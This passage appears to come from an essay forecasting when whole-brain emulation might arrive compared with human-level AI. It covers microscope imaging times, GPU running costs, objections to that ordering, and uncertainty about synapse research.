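Imaging alone would be an enormous job. LICONN, a form of expansion microscopy published in 2025, took about 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Even with microscopes a hundred times faster, finishing in a year would require about 8,900 of them. AI could design better microscopes, but someone would still have to build and run them.

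Early emulations would also be expensive to run. Schons estimates that emulating a human brain would take 20,000 GPUs, which would cost $40,000 an hour if each GPU rents for $2 an hour. Companies that already had human-level AI would have little reason to pay that for ordinary work. The main customers would be people who wanted a copy of a particular person.

There are several objections to this order of events. Emulation could catch up if AI progress stalls, as some critics of language models expect, or if governments halt the development of more capable AI but allow brain research to continue. Research toward emulation might also speed up AI by revealing principles that developers could use long before anyone had a working copy of a brain.

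The time between human-level AI and emulation is even harder to predict. Nobody knows how many experiments researchers will need to learn how synapses change over days and years. If they need a few million, they could run them in parallel and finish quickly, but if they have to observe living brains for decades, an AI's faster thinking would help much less. Anyone who forecasts that emulation is centuries away therefore has to assume either that human-level AI is also very distant or that experiments would remain slow even with its help.
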